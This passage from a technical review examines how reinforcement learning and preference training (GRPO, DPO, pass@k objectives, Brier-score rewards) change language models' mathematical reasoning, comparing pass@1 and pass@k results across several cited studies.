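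One regression in a similar run shows how small the damage can be. The problem was to pool 239, 174 and 83 marbles and find how many must be removed to leave complete piles of ten. Before training, the model calculated a total of 496 and correctly answered 6. Afterwards it did the same arithmetic but answered 490, the number of marbles left.

In a separate comparison, training on 188 failures repeated four times raised pass@1 by 2.9 points, while training on 94 failures repeated eight times raised it by 2.3. The model corrected reachable failures at almost the same rate in both cases. With more distinct problems, it corrected more missed failures (3.9% instead of 2.2%) and lost slightly fewer solved problems (7.6% instead of 8.1%). The difference in pass@1 is too small to establish that variety helped, but there is no sign that extra repetition was better.

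### Which wrong responses teach most

Preference training includes wrong responses in the training data. Plausible mistakes may be more useful than obvious ones, as with Likra's near-miss options.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* used GRPO with a reversed reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate plausible mistakes. A properly formatted response with a wrong answer earned 1 point, plus bonuses based on a reward model's and a judge model's ratings of the reasoning. A right answer earned only the judge model's bonus. A badly formatted response scored −1, so leaving out the answer didn't earn the reward for a wrong one.

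Three other models, which had already been through ordinary GRPO training, then received DPO. The preferred responses were their own right solutions, and the rejected ones were either ordinary wrong samples or the writer's plausible mistakes. The averages over seven tests were:

| Model | GRPO only | DPO with ordinary mistakes | DPO with plausible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
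| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0% | 27.4% | 28.3% |

Training on plausible mistakes gave scores 0.9 to 5.0 points higher than training on ordinary ones. But it improved on GRPO alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, which doesn't follow from the paper's scores. The printed averages are also too low, because each is the sum of seven scores divided by eight.

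The quality of the mistakes mattered when DPO started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the earlier GRPO training. Training on plausible mistakes raised the model's average on five mathematics tests from 33.3% to 34.5%. When the writer's reward left out the reward model's score, the average fell to 32.3%. Without the requirement for a wrong answer, it fell to 27.0%, presumably because DPO then penalised some correct solutions.

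The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of plausibility. The plausible mistakes came from a separate model, so the target models could have learned partly from differences in style during DPO. The paper also doesn't measure how likely the target models were to make these mistakes, which would help show whether training avoided the squeezing effect.

*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2025) reports larger gains from nearly correct solutions. In one example, a customer buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price as $10.80 but subtracts the original $12 from $20.

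A scoring program selected about 10,000 pairs with this kind of mistake, which were then used to train three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. Models trained with DPO on these pairs scored 2.4 to 3.0 points higher on MATH and 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on GSM8K than models trained with DPO on random right-wrong pairs. Training on random pairs lowered MATH accuracy by about one point relative to no DPO.

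The selected pairs also had more carefully chosen correct solutions and different training weights, so the improvement can't be attributed to the near misses alone. The solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how well the method works on a small model's own mistakes. Near misses may also have a drawback, since Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of very similar responses can make the preferred response less likely.

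### Training on corrections

If subtle mistakes are informative, showing a model how to correct them might help even more. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tried this in a small pilot with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, reported in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. GPT-5.6 Sol located an error in each wrong solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A frozen copy of the Qwen model then continued from the error, using the instruction and a worked solution. The researchers kept continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the extra information.

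They trained the models on corrections to 100 questions for the smaller model and 82 for the larger one. The error stayed in the prompt, so the model learned to write the correction but not the mistake. Corrections made up none, a quarter, half or all of the 48 training updates. The other updates used self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the token probabilities of a copy that can see the worked solution. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

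| Updates using corrections | Loss on new corrections | Accuracy after an error | Accuracy on five competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.414 | 91.5% | 60.4% |
| None | 0.441 | 93.8% | 60.2% |
| A quarter | 0.404 | 92.0% | 58.9% |
| Half | 0.384 | 89.3% | 56.5% |
| All | 0.361 | 87.7% | 53.2% |

The falling loss means the model became better at predicting corrections to new questions, but it did not become reliably better at recovering from errors when it had to write the rest of the solution itself. The larger model showed the same pattern more weakly. Its accuracy after an error was 86.9% with corrections alone and 88.5% with none, and its competition average was 2.4 points below the untrained model's.

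The recovery test could have missed a modest benefit because it used only 25 questions for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one, and the untrained models already did well on it. The 7.3-point drop in Qwen3-4B's competition average is stronger evidence of harm, and it appeared in all three training runs.

Qiu and Agarwal checked whether the small dataset had caused the decline. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own successful recoveries from the same errors, matched to the corrections in length. Its competition average was 59.5%, compared with 53.2% after training on the corrections, so the text of the corrections caused most of the decline. The model had produced its own recoveries without seeing the worked solution, so they were probably closer to what it would normally write. Training on corrections also nearly eliminated responses that hit the length limit, and the model may have learned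 to finish too early.

Corrections may work better in preference pairs. When a model's first two attempts were both wrong, Rao and colleagues showed it one of them with the reference answer and asked for a corrected solution. They kept the correction only if the model could recover the final answer from its reasoning alone. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the correction to the original mistake. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 22.2% on the five mathematics tests with this method, compared with 21.7% when trained on ordinary pairs from two samples. Each average varied by about half a point between runs, so this is only weak evidence that the corrections helped.

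## Whether training adds ability or concentrates existing answers

A model that scores higher on a single attempt after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only be more likely to give right answers it already produced some of the time. Researchers try to distinguish these by comparing pass@k before and after training, often with k in the hundreds. If the untrained model catches up when both get 256 attempts, training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but if the trained model stays ahead, it solves problems that the untrained one almost never does.

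### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, code and problems with images. For mathematics, they compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of them that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

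The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the untrained ones typically overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of questions from the Minerva project, the untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained model's lead of nearly 30 points disappeared as k grew.

After training, the models solved almost no problems they hadn't solved before. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once before training and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. In one block of LiveCodeBench problems, a code model solved 23 before training and 20 after, and only one of those 20 was newly solved.

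Some of the AIME successes could be lucky guesses, since the models had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the solutions to the remaining ones with a success rate below 5%. They found at least one sound solution to five of six problems for the base model and four of six for the trained model. But when Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning automatically, the trained model did better on AIME.

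Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model already assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they drw 16 responses from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses fell at the lower end of the perplexity range for the base model's own responses, so the trained model mostly wrote text that was already highly probable under the base model. But two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an average over tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token response is 1% less likely, the perplexity barely changes, but the whole response is about 23,000 times less likely.

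To see how the effect develops, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

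On the new problems, pass@1 rose by 18.1 points, 14.9 of them in the first 150 steps. Pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, but only 0.8 of them in those first 150 steps. After that, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the training set almost 29 times, so much of the loss in pass@256 may come from repeating the same problems for too long.

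Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. Models trained with three of them slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and models trained with all six exceeded it on MATH500, by at most 1.2 points. These results are more consistent with pass@256 changing little at first and falling with prolonged training than with an immediate loss of ability.

Less random output explains only part of the fall in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

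### Which errors GRPO removes

*Beyond Sharpening* measured its four layers of error before and after GRPO, which shows where a gain in pass@1 comes from. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 steps on about 8,000 MATH problems. The results on MATH-500, from 16 samples per problem, were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, temperature 1.0 | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| pass@1, temperature 0.6 | 51.5% | 55.7% |
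| Majority vote | 68.0% | 66.8% |
| pass@16 | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Temperature layer | 12.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Vote layer | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Minority layer | 15.6 points | 16.8 points |
| Unsampled layer | 16.4 points | 16.4 points |

Two-thirds of the 12.6-point gain was a temperature effect that disappears when sampling at 0.6. On five test sets, the trained model's pass@1 at that temperature was between 0.8 points below and 1.4 points above the untrained model's greedy accuracy, so training mostly taught the model to sample less randomly.

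The minority layer grew by the equivalent of six problems out of 500, which may be noise. The fact that it didn't shrink is more informative, because GRPO used the correct answers to its training problems and so, unlike a majority vote, could have taught the model to overturn common mistakes. On harder problems from the AMC, a US school competition, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

*Beyond Sharpening* explains the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k using problems that a model can't yet tell apart. Suppose the usual method gives the answer A, which is right for 70% of the problems, but the other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes B right. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on every problem, its pass@1 is 58% and its pass@16 is 99.9%. If it always answers A, both are 70%. Training for pass@1 therefore favours always answering A, but the model will then have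 no correct samples for the B problems to learn from if it later becomes able to recognise the condition.

For other models, the gain came from responses that had failed before reaching an answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 steps, mainly because the model stopped repeating the problem in a loop. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 1.0 to 5.5 points, but the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points when both the original and trained models had to give an answer at the length limit.

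*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time. These were reachable failures of the kind that Liu and colleagues selected for GapFT, and most could be solved within a few samples. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, in addition to a much larger effect from formatting.

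### Finishing, reliability and newly solved problems

Models that reason at length before answering often run out of tokens, so a higher score may only mean that they finish more often. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models from which their developers had started reinforcement learning. Yang drew eight samples per problem and split each change in pass@1 into three parts:

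- finishing, which is the gain from answering before the token limit
- reliability, which is the gain from being right more often once finished
- reach, which is what the trained model scores on problems where the untrained one finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the models swapped

The subtraction in the last part matters because a model often fails all eight attempts at a problem it can solve. At a success rate of 5% per attempt, this happens 66% of the time.

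At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score. At the longer limits that most developers had used in training, reliability contributed more. Averaged over the 20 models, finishing added 1.7 points on physics problems, reliability added 2.6 and reach added 0.3. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets.

Training also lost about as many problems as it gained. Across 18 of the pairs and 300 physics problems, at a limit of 16,000 tokens, there were 392 cases in which only the trained model solved a problem and 457 in which only the untrained one did. Yang examined 121 of the apparent gains more closely:

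| Outcome of the check | Problems |
|---|---|
| The untrained model solved it within 56 more samples | 87 |
| The trained model's advantage disappeared when both models answered again | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model had better physics | 3 |

A second group of 23 problems contained two more real gains, which makes five in 144.

Zhang and colleagues, who had made a base model begin its answers with "Alright", found a similar inflation on eight problems that their base and trained models had failed in all 16 samples but a third system had solved at least once. That system's success rate was 9.4% in the samples used to select the problems and 3.6% when they drew 256 samples. Any list of newly solved problems needs fresh samples from both models, because choosing problems that a model solved favors those it solved by luck.

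Yang also asked whether the trained models had learned new steps. A language model compared right solutions from the trained models with wrong ones from the untrained models and identified the step that made the difference. A second reader then searched the untrained model's other samples for each of these steps and found all 26. In 17 cases, the untrained model's wrong solutions stated the step but failed to carry it through.

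The strict definition of reach excludes every problem on which the untrained model ran out of tokens even once. If every problem the untrained model never answers correctly counts as unsolved, reach rises to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a model known for its long training. The main physics set also contained only problems that a separate 8-billion-parameter model could sometimes solve, which limits how many newly solved problems could appear. But reach was still only −0.6 to +1.8 points on 671 harder problems without this filter.

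### Problems that stay unsolved

An average score can hide which problems improve. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) tracked results on the 30 AIME 2025 problems while training the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. The problems fell into three groups: those with no right answer in 32 attempts before training, a medium group with an initial pass@1 of 3.8%, and an easy group with an initial pass@1 of 22.7%. Results on the easy problems improved greatly, but most of the initially unsolved problems still had no right answer in 32 attempts at the end of training.

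Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer, and proposes Never Give Up, a training method for hard problems. The AIME problems were test problems, so a lack of rewards on them can't be the direct cause. Training presumably strengthened the skills used in easier problems and did little for skills used only in the hardest ones.

GRPO learns nothing from a training problem that the model fails on every attempt, because no attempt earns a reward. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives this as the reason pass@k stays unchanged at large k. Earlier work had also identified hard problems that the model occasionally solved but on which it improved very little. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the model does improve on such problems, at about a third of the usual rate, and that which problems fall into this group depends heavily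 on how researchers construct it.

The choice of training problems can determine whether pass@k rises or falls. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training only on hard problems raised pass@128, and training only on easy ones lowered it. But long training on the hard problems lowered pass@1, because the model lost the ability to solve easy ones. GapFT had a similar drawback when its training data left out problems the model already solved.

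### Evidence that training can add solutions

The most detailed case for new ability comes from an artificial task in which a program can check every step. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then trained it with GRPO to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, rewarding it only for reaching the target.

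On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more than 256 tokens, so the model needs shortcuts that combine several rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one step. Its original training data contained only single-rule steps.

Before GRPO, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After GRPO, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, although the training set contained none from either level. Valid shortcuts became more frequent from about iteration 5,000 of training and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500, so most of this change would not have appeared in a shorter run.

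The first rewards must have come from problems the model could already solve some of the time. Single-rule steps were enough to solve 60% of the training problems. The model could presumably discover a shortcut on one of these and later use it on a problem that required several shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model only on its own successful responses. It improved faster at first but soon levelled off, because a successful response can contain an invalid shortcut, and this method reinforces everything in the response. GRPO also learns from the failures. Suppose two of eight responses succeed, and the same invalid shortcut appears in one success and five failures. Before scaling, each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the shortcut's total is 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.5. GRPO therefore makes the shortcut less likely, whereas training only on the successes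 would make it more likely.

The central result also held for Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model found valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training, and it could apply them to new variables.

Part of this gain is what Yang calls finishing, because the token limit makes the hard problems hard, and the original model might solve some of them with a higher limit. But the trained model, besides writing less, learned valid combined steps that were absent from its original training data and reused them on new problems. Whether that counts as a new ability or a better use of old ones depends partly on the definition. Training let the model solve, within 16 attempts, problems it had previously failed 1,024 times.

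Abdulsalam and colleagues cite two earlier papers with similar conclusions. Yuan and others (2025) studied how reinforcement learning combines skills in a controlled synthetic task, and ProRL (2025) tested prolonged training. Both presented evidence of behaviour that the starting model did not show even when sampled extensively. According to *ProRL Summary*, ProRL uses a modified GRPO that keeps the model's output from becoming too concentrated early on. Sun, Cao and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning can discover something new, but "only when trained wisely".

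A more practical example is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. The starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the task. On 300 problems, the version trained by reinforcement learning was ahead at every k:

| Result within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 256 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 33 |
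| Only the starting model solved it | 1 |
| Neither solved it | 10 |

The trained model's pass@8 (88.2%) was higher than the starting model's pass@256 (85.7%). The gap between the two models did shrink, from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256. If it kept shrinking by 2.4 points with each doubling of k, the starting model would catch up after roughly 5,000 attempts, far more than the tens or hundreds that starting models needed in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests.

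### A curriculum with a few outside solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend the range of problems that a model can solve by concentrating on those at its edge. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Draw up to 256 samples per problem and record which attempt first succeeds.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems. Ten are problems that the model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts, and ten are problems just beyond its limit of 256.
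3. Run GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty, with enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

Three rounds of training on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the untrained models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The three rounds also raised every model's average pass@1.

The training differed from ordinary training in both the choice of problems and the source of some solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that the curriculum alone would have worked. Only sixty solutions came from the teacher, but they were for exactly the problems from which GRPO learns nothing, and a single worked example had been enough to unlock some of the password-locked models. The result is good evidence that a small amount of outside help can raise pass@k at large k, but much weaker evidence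 that a model can do this with only its own samples.

Outside help doesn't always work. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved and supplied the physical setup of each problem in five ways. None of the five clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. For two released models whose training had included similar help, Yang measured a reach of at most 1.8 points over their starting models.

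### Why the results differ

Longer training only partly explains why some models gain new ability. Results from ProRL and the string-rewriting task support this explanation, but in Yue and colleagues' experiment, pass@256 fell as training continued. Among Yang's 20 models, the number of training steps had almost no relation to a stricter measure of newly solved problems (a rank correlation of 0.13). Yue and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 2,000 problems, so extra steps may help only if the model still has something new to learn from them.

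The starting model's success on the task probably matters more. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of MATH500 with 256 attempts per problem, so training could have added at most 19 of the 500 problems. The models had much more room to improve on program specifications and string rewriting. *AuXSpec* notes that earlier work on prolonged training also found the largest expansion where the starting model was weak. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) is a mathematics test with more room for improvement. At least one of a group of base models with up to 8 billion parameters failed each of its 181 problems in 1,024 attempts, and all of the models failed 41 of them.

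A model can improve greatly on practical tasks even if it improves less on the hardest problems than on the easy ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) trained a model to fix real software issues. On SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model had not seen in training, pass@1 rose from 44% to 77%. However, GRPO improved the easier tasks most, and the slope of the pass@k curve fell from 0.39 to 0.34, so extra attempts added less.

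The 27- and 32-billion-parameter models in these comparisons are large for this research but much smaller than the leading commercial models. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the test on the leading models because developers don't usually release the versions from before reinforcement learning. Results on small models, often after a few hundred training steps, may not predict how a larger model changes after much longer training on more varied tasks.

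### Preference training

DPO on a model's own right and wrong answers can produce the same pattern as GRPO. After one round of DPO in Tu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gained ten points in pass@1 on MATH500, while its pass@8 hardly changed. This suggests the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. But eight attempts are too few to show whether the model lost rare solutions or gained new ones.

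DPO may neglect hard problems less than GRPO does, because it can give equal weight to every problem that yields a pair. If one pair per problem is chosen from 30 samples, a problem with a 5% success rate gets on average about four-fifths of the weight of one with a 50% success rate. Under GRPO, before scaling, it gets about a fifth.

How answers are labelled right or wrong may matter as much as the training method. Song and colleagues, who used fine-tuning rather than DPO, attributed their model's loss of pass@k at large k to wrong answers that the model had marked as right. The same errors would affect preference pairs built from a model's own judgements. Labelling answers by comparing them with reference answers removes that cause, but DPO can still make rare right answers rarer through the squeezing effect.

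## Penalising the most common wrong answer, and training for pass@k directly

*Beyond Sharpening* (Zhengyuan Fan) found that GRPO raised pass@1 but did not shrink the minority layer, where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. The paper attributes this to the objective, because pass@1 does not reward a model for keeping less likely answers available. One remedy is to penalise wrong answers more heavily the more common they are. Another is to train for pass@k instead of pass@1.

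### Splitting pass@1 into two parts

Fan treats the answer distribution as a forecast of the right answer and grades it with the Brier score, a measure that dates from 1950 and was first used for weather forecasts. Let q(a) be the probability the model gives to answer a, and let a* be the right answer. The score is one minus the squared error of the forecast:

Brier = 1 − (1 − q(a*))² − (sum of q(a)² over the wrong answers)

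A perfect forecast scores 1. Expanding the first square gives

Brier = 2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²

where the sum now covers every answer, including the right one. Since q(a*) is the model's pass@1 on this problem, rearranging gives

pass@1 = ½ Brier + ½ Σ q(a)²

The sum of the squared answer probabilities is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. It rises whenever one answer becomes dominant, whether or not that answer is right.

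In Fan's main example, the right answer has a probability of 0.15, a common wrong answer has 0.50, and seven other wrong answers have 0.05 each. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.29, including 0.25 from the common wrong answer. The Brier score is 0.30 − 0.29, or 0.01. Half the Brier score contributes only 0.005 to the pass@1 of 0.15, and the agreement term contributes the other 0.145.

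The two parts favour different behaviour in the earlier example, where the model can't yet tell the problems apart and A is right for 70% of them and B for the rest. Always answering A gives the highest pass@1, but half the Brier score then averages 0.20, compared with 0.29 if the model answers A 70% of the time. The Brier score is highest when the model's probabilities match the true proportions, so the model still answers B 30% of the time. Fan proves that no other label-free term has this effect when subtracted from pass@1. Subtracting half of the term leaves the model overconfident, and subtracting twice the term spreads its answers too evenly.

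### Training without the agreement term

Fan's method, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), starts by training on the Brier score alone. Each sample's reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the current probability of its answer. In the example, the right answer gets 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, the common wrong answer gets −0.50 and each rare one gets −0.05. The average reward is −0.14. Subtracting it gives the scores in the last column, next to those from ordinary pass@1 training:

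| Answer | Probability | Score under pass@1 | Score under the Brier objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.15 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Common wrong | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| Each of seven other wrong answers | 0.05 | −0.15 | +0.09 |

The penalty on the common wrong answer is 2.4 times as large, and the rare wrong answers now get a small reward. But in this example pass@1 training also penalises the common wrong answer, so the agreement term weakens the penalty without reversing it. According to Fan, the main damage comes through parameters that all problems share. On most problems, the right answer is already the most common one, so the combined update mainly teaches the model to favour its most common answers, including on problems where they are wrong.

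When every sample is wrong, pass@1 training has no signal. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.60 and eight others have 0.05 each. The Brier objective gives the common answer a score of −0.22 and each rare one +0.33. The model then produces a wider range of answers, but nothing directs it towards the right one. The method also counts all responses without a final answer as the same wrong answer, so it penalises frequent formatting failures.

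In practice, PSPO estimates an answer's probability from the share of the other samples in the group that agree with it. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, would restore part of the agreement term, with a weight of 1/7 for groups of eight. Fan derives a correction that removes this bias for groups of three or more.

Over the last fifth of training, PSPO gradually restores the agreement term and ends with ordinary pass@1 training. This makes the model favour a single answer more strongly after it has had time to learn which problems need the less common answer.

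### Evidence from simulations and from language models

Fan tested PSPO only in simulations, on a small model with five possible answers per problem. The problems came in 20 types, and each type had a usual answer that was right 45% to 85% of the time. In the setting that favoured PSPO most clearly, the model learned to recognise the exceptions at a tenth of the rate at which it learned to favour the usual answer. The results on 4,000 test problems were:

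| Training | pass@1, T = 1.0 | pass@1, T = 0.6 | Most common answer right | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.9% | 78.1% | 78.7% | 86.6% |
| MaxRL | 75.9% | 79.4% | 81.6% | 96.1% |
| PSPO, Brier stage only | 72.3% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 97.8% |
| PSPO, both stages | 75.4% | 78.8% | 80.8% | 95.8% |

The paper's headline gain in pass@16, from 86.6% to 97.8%, comes from the Brier stage alone, which had a lower pass@1 than GRPO. Full PSPO kept most of that gain and slightly beat GRPO at a temperature of 0.6. However, MaxRL, an existing method that gives extra weight to problems with rare successes, did slightly better than full PSPO on all four measures. These results support changing the objective more than they support PSPO in particular.

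The benefit also depends on the exceptions having some feature that the model can learn to recognise. When nothing distinguished them, the Brier stage raised pass@16 to 90.3%, compared with 64.5% for GRPO, but its pass@1 was 46.6%, below the 49.0% before training. Fan built the difference in learning speeds into the simulation, and nobody knows yet whether large language models learn in the same way. PSPO also cannot find a right answer that the model never samples.

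*SanSi* (2026) used the same kind of reward to train a model that chooses between options. Accuracy was about the same as with a supervised loss (71.6% to 71.7% in three runs, against 71.3% to 72.6%), and the model's probabilities matched its accuracy slightly better in every run. These results show that the reward can train a real model, but not that it preserves rare correct answers better than GRPO does.

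Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) ran the closest test on language models in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on mathematics with two modified versions of GRPO. One penalised answers that were repeated within a group of samples. The other gave a bonus to answers that had rarely come up in training and penalised common ones. Both beat GRPO on almost every measure from pass@1 to pass@32. A version with only the bonus solved more training problems but did not consistently improve test results, perhaps because it encouraged the model to revisit answers already marked wrong.

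Song and colleagues also found evidence that training on one problem affects the model's answers to others through shared parameters. On unsolved problems, the trained model gave fewer different answers than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. GRPO learns nothing from a problem until a sample solves it, so these answers would have stayed as varied as before if the problems were independent.

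Rare right answers can disappear in this way before training rewards them. If a right answer has a probability of 1%, a group of eight samples misses it 92% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes this explanation for the fall in pass@k at large k. Zhou's remedy keeps the model closer to its untrained version. On a set of olympiad-level problems, it improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k over GRPO.

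### How pass@k changes the weight of each problem

Training for pass@k rewards a set of k attempts if at least one is right. For a problem with success probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

∇[1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

Since ∇p is the pass@1 gradient, pass@k training pushes in the same direction on any single problem and changes only the size of the push. The size of ∇p also depends on p. As in the earlier comparison of DPO and GRPO, it is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) if other things are equal. At k = 8 this gives:

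| Success probability p | Weight, 8(1 − p)^7 | Push under pass@1, p(1 − p) | Push under pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.00002 |

Pass@1 training updates the model most on problems it solves half the time, while pass@8 training updates it most on those it solves about one time in nine. Pass@8 training has almost no effect on problems the model usually solves. The model still learns nothing from problems it never solves (p = 0), and unlike the Brier objective, pass@8 training treats all wrong answers to a problem alike.

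According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Yunhao Tang and others were the first to propose reinforcement learning for pass@k. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, combined the idea with a variant of GRPO. Their method considers every possible set of k sampled responses to a problem and gives a set a reward of 1 if it contains a correct response. Each response's score is the average of the scores of the sets it belongs to. A formula gives this average directly.

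If two of eight responses are right and k = 4, a right response scores +0.52 and a wrong one −0.17. GRPO with the same scaling would give +1.73 and −0.58. If six of the eight are right, every set of four contains a right response, so all scores are zero and the problem no longer contributes to training.

### Results of training for pass@k

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary pass@1 training, pass@k training, and pass@k training followed by pass@1 training. In the table, each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k:

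| Model and tests | Untrained | pass@1 training | pass@k training | pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, puzzles | 4.7 / 10.1% | 12.9 / 21.3% | 17.9 / 29.8% | 30.8 / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, puzzles | 10.9 / 21.6% | 45.2 / 56.0% | 44.5 / 57.4% | 46.8 / 57.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 24.6 / 54.9% | 28.8 / 57.6% | 29.0 / 60.9% | 31.4 / 58.6% |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, problems with images | 62.9 / 76.4% | 63.7 / 78.9% | 63.0 / 80.0% | 64.4 / 80.7% |

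Pass@k training gave a higher pass@k than ordinary training in all four rows, with a similar or higher pass@1. Adding pass@1 training afterwards gave the highest pass@1 every time, though some of that advantage may come from training for longer.

The large gain for the 7-billion-parameter model came partly from cryptographic puzzles, where its pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone, and pass@k training gave it little overall advantage. Pass@k training may therefore help most when ordinary training gets stuck.

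Pass@k training gives some wrong responses credit for belonging to a successful set, so Chen and colleagues tested whether rewarding random wrong responses would also work. Giving 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses the reward for a right one made the model worse, and larger shares made it worse still.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, found a clearer trade-off when they trained models for different values of k. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

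| Test | pass@1, trained for k = 1 | pass@1, trained for k = 8 | pass@16, trained for k = 1 | pass@16, trained for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| HumanEval (code) | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, easy subset (visual puzzles) | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

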